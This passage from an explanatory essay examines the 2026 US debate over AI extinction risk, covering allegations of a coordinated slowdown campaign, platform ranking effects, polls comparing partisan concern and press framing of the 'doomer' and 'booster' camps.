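The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the broadest version of the charge. It treats Coxon's resignation, a July open letter from AI company employees and the response to the Hugging Face attack as parts of one premeditated effort. Much of its evidence consists of shared funders and former jobs. For example, a leader of one group that helped with the letter had worked at a charity that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. In a field with few large donors, such links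 are easy to find whether or not anyone is coordinating, and the same method would suggest that All-In is an arm of the White House.

The evidence therefore supports a planned announcement with some professional help, and Coxon may not have been candid about this. A "psyop" would require more, such as organisers who invented the alarm or researchers who didn't believe what they posted, and none of these reports shows either. Obsolete also argues that if money could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. That isn't quite decisive, since a small push can start something that then spreads without help, but it does mean that most of the spread needs another explanation.

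### Do platforms favour the anti-doomers?

There is a case that X amplifies dismissal of AI extinction risk. The statistician Nate Silver argues that its software favours right-leaning accounts, and Protos' *Nate Silver says X is rigged* cites the 5,000-user experiment in his support. Bier replied that Silver's data were inaccurate and that paywalled posts naturally rank lower. Since Trump and other leading Republicans now dismiss extinction risk, a feed that favours the right might also favour that view. But the experiment took place three years before the issue became partisan, and it didn't measure opinions about AI.

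Coxon's post is evidence against the idea, since it was a warning that reached far more people than similar earlier ones. X's owner, Musk, has also endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. It seems more likely that ranking helps strong claims on both sides. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that rewarded engagement and adapted to each user polarised its audience and led people to more extreme material. If the same happens in the AI debate, ranking puts people like Narayanan and Kapoor at a disadvantage, because their view takes several paragraphs to state and gives neither side much to be angry about.

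Platforms could rank posts differently, possibly at little cost to themselves. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 social media users. It found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes named in advance: polarisation, positive experiences and active time on the platform. It concludes that a feed can reduce polarisation without losing engagement, which matters to companies that sell advertising.

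## How do outsiders see the split?

Most Americans belong to neither camp. In polls from autumn 2026, majorities thought AI carried at least some risk of destroying humanity and wanted more rules for it, but few counted AI among their top issues. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, though the two parties' voters were much closer to each other than Amodei and Huang are.

### Four polls in five weeks

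Pollsters asked about the danger repeatedly after Coxon resigned on 8 September. In the table below, Politico's results come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and Quinnipiac's from its own release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AP-NORC figures come from an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, and ABC's from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac's dates and sample come from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet linked to Hezbollah.

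| Poll | Dates (2026) | Adults | What people rated | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | The speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast" |
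| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high" |

Someone who saw only the main results might think that fear of extinction halved within a month. Most of the difference comes from which answers each pollster added up. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group it is 37%. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only somewhat concerned, which leaves 38% who were very concerned. ABC's 33% counts only people who called the risk high. So roughly a third of Americans, or slightly more, gave a strong answer in each poll. (Three different questions wouldn't normally agree this well, so some of the match is probably luck.)

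The wording also matters, because Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially" happen. A person who puts the chance at 1% can sensibly be somewhat concerned about that, but would probably tell ABC that the risk wasn't high. ABC also asked about extinction alongside other dangers, such as hacking and job losses, and people may have saved "high" for the ones they thought more likely.

AP-NORC didn't ask about extinction, and someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or privacy. Its result is useful mainly because other pollsters have asked nearly the same question. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's poll seven months later. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. That option seems to have drawn people away from "about right"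 and "too slowly", which both had lower shares in Pew's poll than in AP-NORC's. The September warnings may therefore have changed few minds about speed, although the different answer options could hide a small shift.

Answer options also affect how many people seem to want a pause. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. It seems that many of Politico's 48% would have chosen something milder than a pause if the poll had offered it.

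### Have the parties moved apart?

In Politico's September poll, 72% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 11 points. In ABC's October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, a gap of 16 points. Trump called the danger a hoax between the two polls. That may have swayed his supporters, but the wider gap isn't good evidence of it, because the polls compared different groups and used different measures of risk.

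The two polls can't establish this. Politico sorted people by their vote and ABC by their party, and the two gaps measure different answers. Counting only Politico's two strongest answers reduces its gap to 9 points, which would make the apparent change larger but no more reliable. Politico was also still interviewing people on 14 September, when Trump posted, so its poll isn't a clean "before" measurement.

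If each party's group in each poll had about 700 people, the margin of error would be about 5 points on each gap and about 7 points on the difference between the gaps. The change from 11 to 16 points could then be due to chance, even if the polls had asked identical questions.

Two polls from about March 2026 show how easily such comparisons mislead. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Among Republicans, the figure was 58%. When YouGov asked that month whether "a technology" would end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Comparing ABC's October result with the Fox poll would suggest a large drop in Republican concern over seven months, while comparing it with YouGov's would suggest little change.

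Polls that repeat the same question are much better evidence. The Pew Research Center figures in the table come from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), and the extinction figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Question | Earlier | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 2021: Republicans 45%, Democrats 31% | Republicans 49%, Democrats 56% |
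| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 58% | Republicans 68%, Democrats 75% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023: conservatives 45%, liberals 42% | Conservatives 44%, liberals 61% |

On Pew's first question, Republicans were more worried than Democrats by 14 points in 2021 and by 9 in 2024. The parties were about level in 2025, and Democrats are now more worried by 7 points. Since 2023, worry has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have changed little.

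This looks like people sorting themselves by political identity, but it began before the autumn. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) dates the latest survey to 22–28 June, more than two months before Coxon resigned. Trump may still have contributed, because his administration had been promoting AI since January 2025.

YouGov's question is the most relevant here because it is about extinction. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. A gap has since opened between liberals and conservatives, mainly because liberals have become much more worried and conservatives have hardly changed. That is a problem for any theory in which Trump talked his own side out of its fears. But two measurements three years apart can't show how much of the change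 happened in September.

There is also evidence that party matters little. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. CBS News found in September 2026 that views didn't closely follow party or age. Yet in a YouGov poll that began the day CBS's ended, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). YouGov's question named no particular danger, so people may have been more likely to answer with their general feelings about AI, which by then included their feelings about Trump's position on it.

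The ABC poll allows a fairer comparison, because the same pollster put all these questions to Americans in the same week:

| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 |
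| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |

Extinction is one of the less partisan questions in the table. The widest gap is on inequality, which divided the parties long before chatbots became a concern. People under 30 were also more likely than those aged 40 and over to think AI was bad for society (65% compared with 53%), a gap nearly as large as the one between the parties.

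Repeating an earlier survey question with a similar sample would better test what happened in September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is well placed to do this. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same core questions and results by party, but the second ended on 19 July.

Polls from other countries can help separate the effect of the news from that of American politics. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the September warnings, suggests that concern has grown in Britain too. American party loyalty is unlikely to be the main reason for that rise, since few Britons think of themselves as Republicans or Democrats.

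### Worried, but mostly about other things

Voters agree about policy more than their politicians do. In early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view. By September, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to Quinnipiac. About 8 in 10 told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

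Harris and Trump voters are more divided over pausing AI development. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters favoured a pause and 28% favoured continuing, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%. Even so, Trump's view that AI needs no guardrail except a smart president seems to have limited support among his own voters.

The public doesn't share the priorities of people who warn of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. In ABC's poll, far more respondents saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or job losses (65%) than of extinction. Their ranking is closer to Ng's or Mitchell's than to Yudkowsky's, but the third who see a high risk of extinction are unlikely to agree with Ng that the idea is "ridiculous".

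Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat AI as a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of all voters surveyed, 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority.

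Jain's title is harsh, since there are other explanations besides not caring. Some respondents may have been answering a question they had never considered. Others may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the *Terminator* films when the Associated Press interviewed him, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." (His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.) People may also use the extinction question to express a general dislike of AI. Whatever the reason, a politician who saw only the 27% would overestimate how many votes depend on the issue.

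AI's importance to voters is growing from a low base. In January, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more in a year than any other. After Coxon's resignation, it ranked 22nd.

### Whom do people trust?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% said they had no trust in them, 29% said not much, and 3% said a lot.

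About half of the respondents to a Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Someone can believe that Amodei is afraid of AI and still not trust him to build it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, which suggests that this theory, popular among anti-doomers of very different politics, has persuaded only about a quarter of the public.

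The political parties don't do well either, but their ratings depend heavily on the answer options. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% chose Democrats and 33% thought neither party was up to it (The Washington Times, 2026). *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that a Fox News poll the next month had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%. Only 3% in the Fox poll didn't pick a party, probably because it pushed people to choose, not because they had gained confidence in both parties within a few weeks.

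ABC's version is more informative because its pollsters have asked about party trust more than once. In April Americans were about evenly divided between the parties. By October Democrats had a small lead, with 26% trusting them more and 19% trusting Republicans more, but 49% trusted neither. AP-NORC found that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI.

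In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. About two thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in both the AP-NORC and ABC polls. Among Republicans, 80% of the "MAGA" group approved, compared with 49% of the rest. These approval figures reflect opinions of Trump as much as of AI, and they don't show how many of the 80% think the risk of extinction from AI is a hoax.

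### What the press made of one poll

Outlets with very different politics reported the Politico poll in similar ways. The conservative outlet The Blaze said left and right had "the same fear". Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, by a liberal editor, also found little difference between the parties. Both added that a belief isn't true just because most people hold it. Their reading of the poll is reasonable, since the 11-point gap, though real, is small by the standards of American politics.

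Talking Points Memo took the result mainly as a sign of how much people dislike AI. It described fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate ways of expressing hostility to AI. That may be the best short interpretation, and it would help explain Jain's voters, who expect extinction but don't make it a priority.

The progressive site Common Dreams used the poll to help make its case against the industry in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. It put the extinction figure next to an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats and 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. It also quoted Politico's claim that the results signal an emerging "tech-skeptical realignment" of American politics. One poll is weak evidence for a realignment, particularly when so few voters rank AI near the top of their concerns.

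Other outlets exaggerated or garbled the numbers. The poll doesn't support Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, because Politico asked about the size of the risk, and two fifths of that majority chose "moderate". TRT Haber wrote that 70% of Harris voters considered the risk moderate. That figure seems to include everyone who called it moderate or worse, so readers would have missed the many Harris voters who thought the risk was greater.

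### A war, a family quarrel or a false choice?

Stories about the camps are more combative. The Standard's headline "Doomers and boosters" divides the debate in two, as does any televised debate with a motion and two teams. The two-sided framing is easy to follow and describes Trump's argument with Amodei well enough, but it leaves out Gebru, who opposes both sides, and the 47% who told Quinnipiac that they would slow AI development without stopping it. Texas Public Radio's guide to half a dozen factions is harder to remember, but more people would find their own view in it.

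Some outsiders also see the split as a quarrel within one Silicon Valley subculture. There is a good deal of truth in this, since many of the people involved have worked at the same companies, and three of them shared a Turing Award. This view appeals to both left and right, as attacks on effective altruism in the New York Post and The New Republic showed. Readers of those attacks might conclude that the whole argument is about the strange habits of rich people in San Francisco.

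This framing of the split worked better before September 2026, when Sanders and Bannon headlined the same forum and the president joined in. It also encourages people to judge an argument by who started it.

Critics of the industry such as Lennard prefer a third account, in which the extinction debate is a false choice that leaves out the harm AI already does. This is often a fair complaint about coverage, because a story about whether Huang or Amodei is right about the end of the world can easily omit surveillance, weapons and working conditions. Common Dreams, however, covered both extinction and present harms in one article. The account also describes public opinion poorly. More people told ABC they saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines found no sign that one worry displaces the other.

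Some outsiders dislike both camps. Tenbarge doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone, and sees the warnings as a campaign by billionaires. The Blaze's poll story links to another article headlined "Big AI broke the internet. Now it wants everyone else to fix it", so a conservative outlet can distrust the industry without sharing the left's reasons.

Ordinary people's views can be just as hard to place in either the doomer or the booster camp. The Associated Press interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons and worries about its effects on children. She is frustrated that Trump opposes regulation and doubts that Democrats would do better. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, fears that AI will make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but says its speed doesn't bother her. These two interviews don't represent the whole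 country.

### Do labels and messengers change minds?

The word "doomer" might lead readers to dismiss a warning as part of the speaker's identity, or to assume that the speaker thinks extinction is certain. A researcher could test this by giving randomly chosen readers versions of an article that differ only in the label, then asking how likely they think extinction is and whether they would trust the speaker. Asking about trust matters because the label could damage the speaker's reputation without changing readers' beliefs about AI.

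Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by a consultancy that tests political messages, describes a related test of who delivers the warning. In the first round, the consultancy told people to worry about catastrophic AI risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. This was before Trump's posts, so conservatives resisted the message without his cue. Because the message named all three men together, it is hard to tell whether conservatives distrusted one of them in particular, disliked appeals to authority, or found the danger implausible.

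The result is awkward for campaigners who rely on the fears of AI's own builders. People who already distrust those builders may take an alarming statement from one of them as another reason for distrust. Quinnipiac's 74% suggests there are many such people, though Politico's finding on sincerity suggests a good number of them believe the fear is real.

Public disagreement among experts could also either raise or lower concern. Readers might decide that nobody knows and ignore the subject, or they might decide that a danger experts can't agree on deserves precautions. In the two live events that measured opinion before and after an argument, the Munk Debate's audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, while the Harvard audience became more worried. Neither event had a comparison group that heard only one side, so the changes may reflect the speakers' skill or speaking time rather than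 the effect of seeing experts disagree.

Campaigners may be able to win support for rules without settling these disputes. In Engagious' first round, people supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risks. These included an emergency "kill switch" for AI companies and stronger export controls on AI chips.
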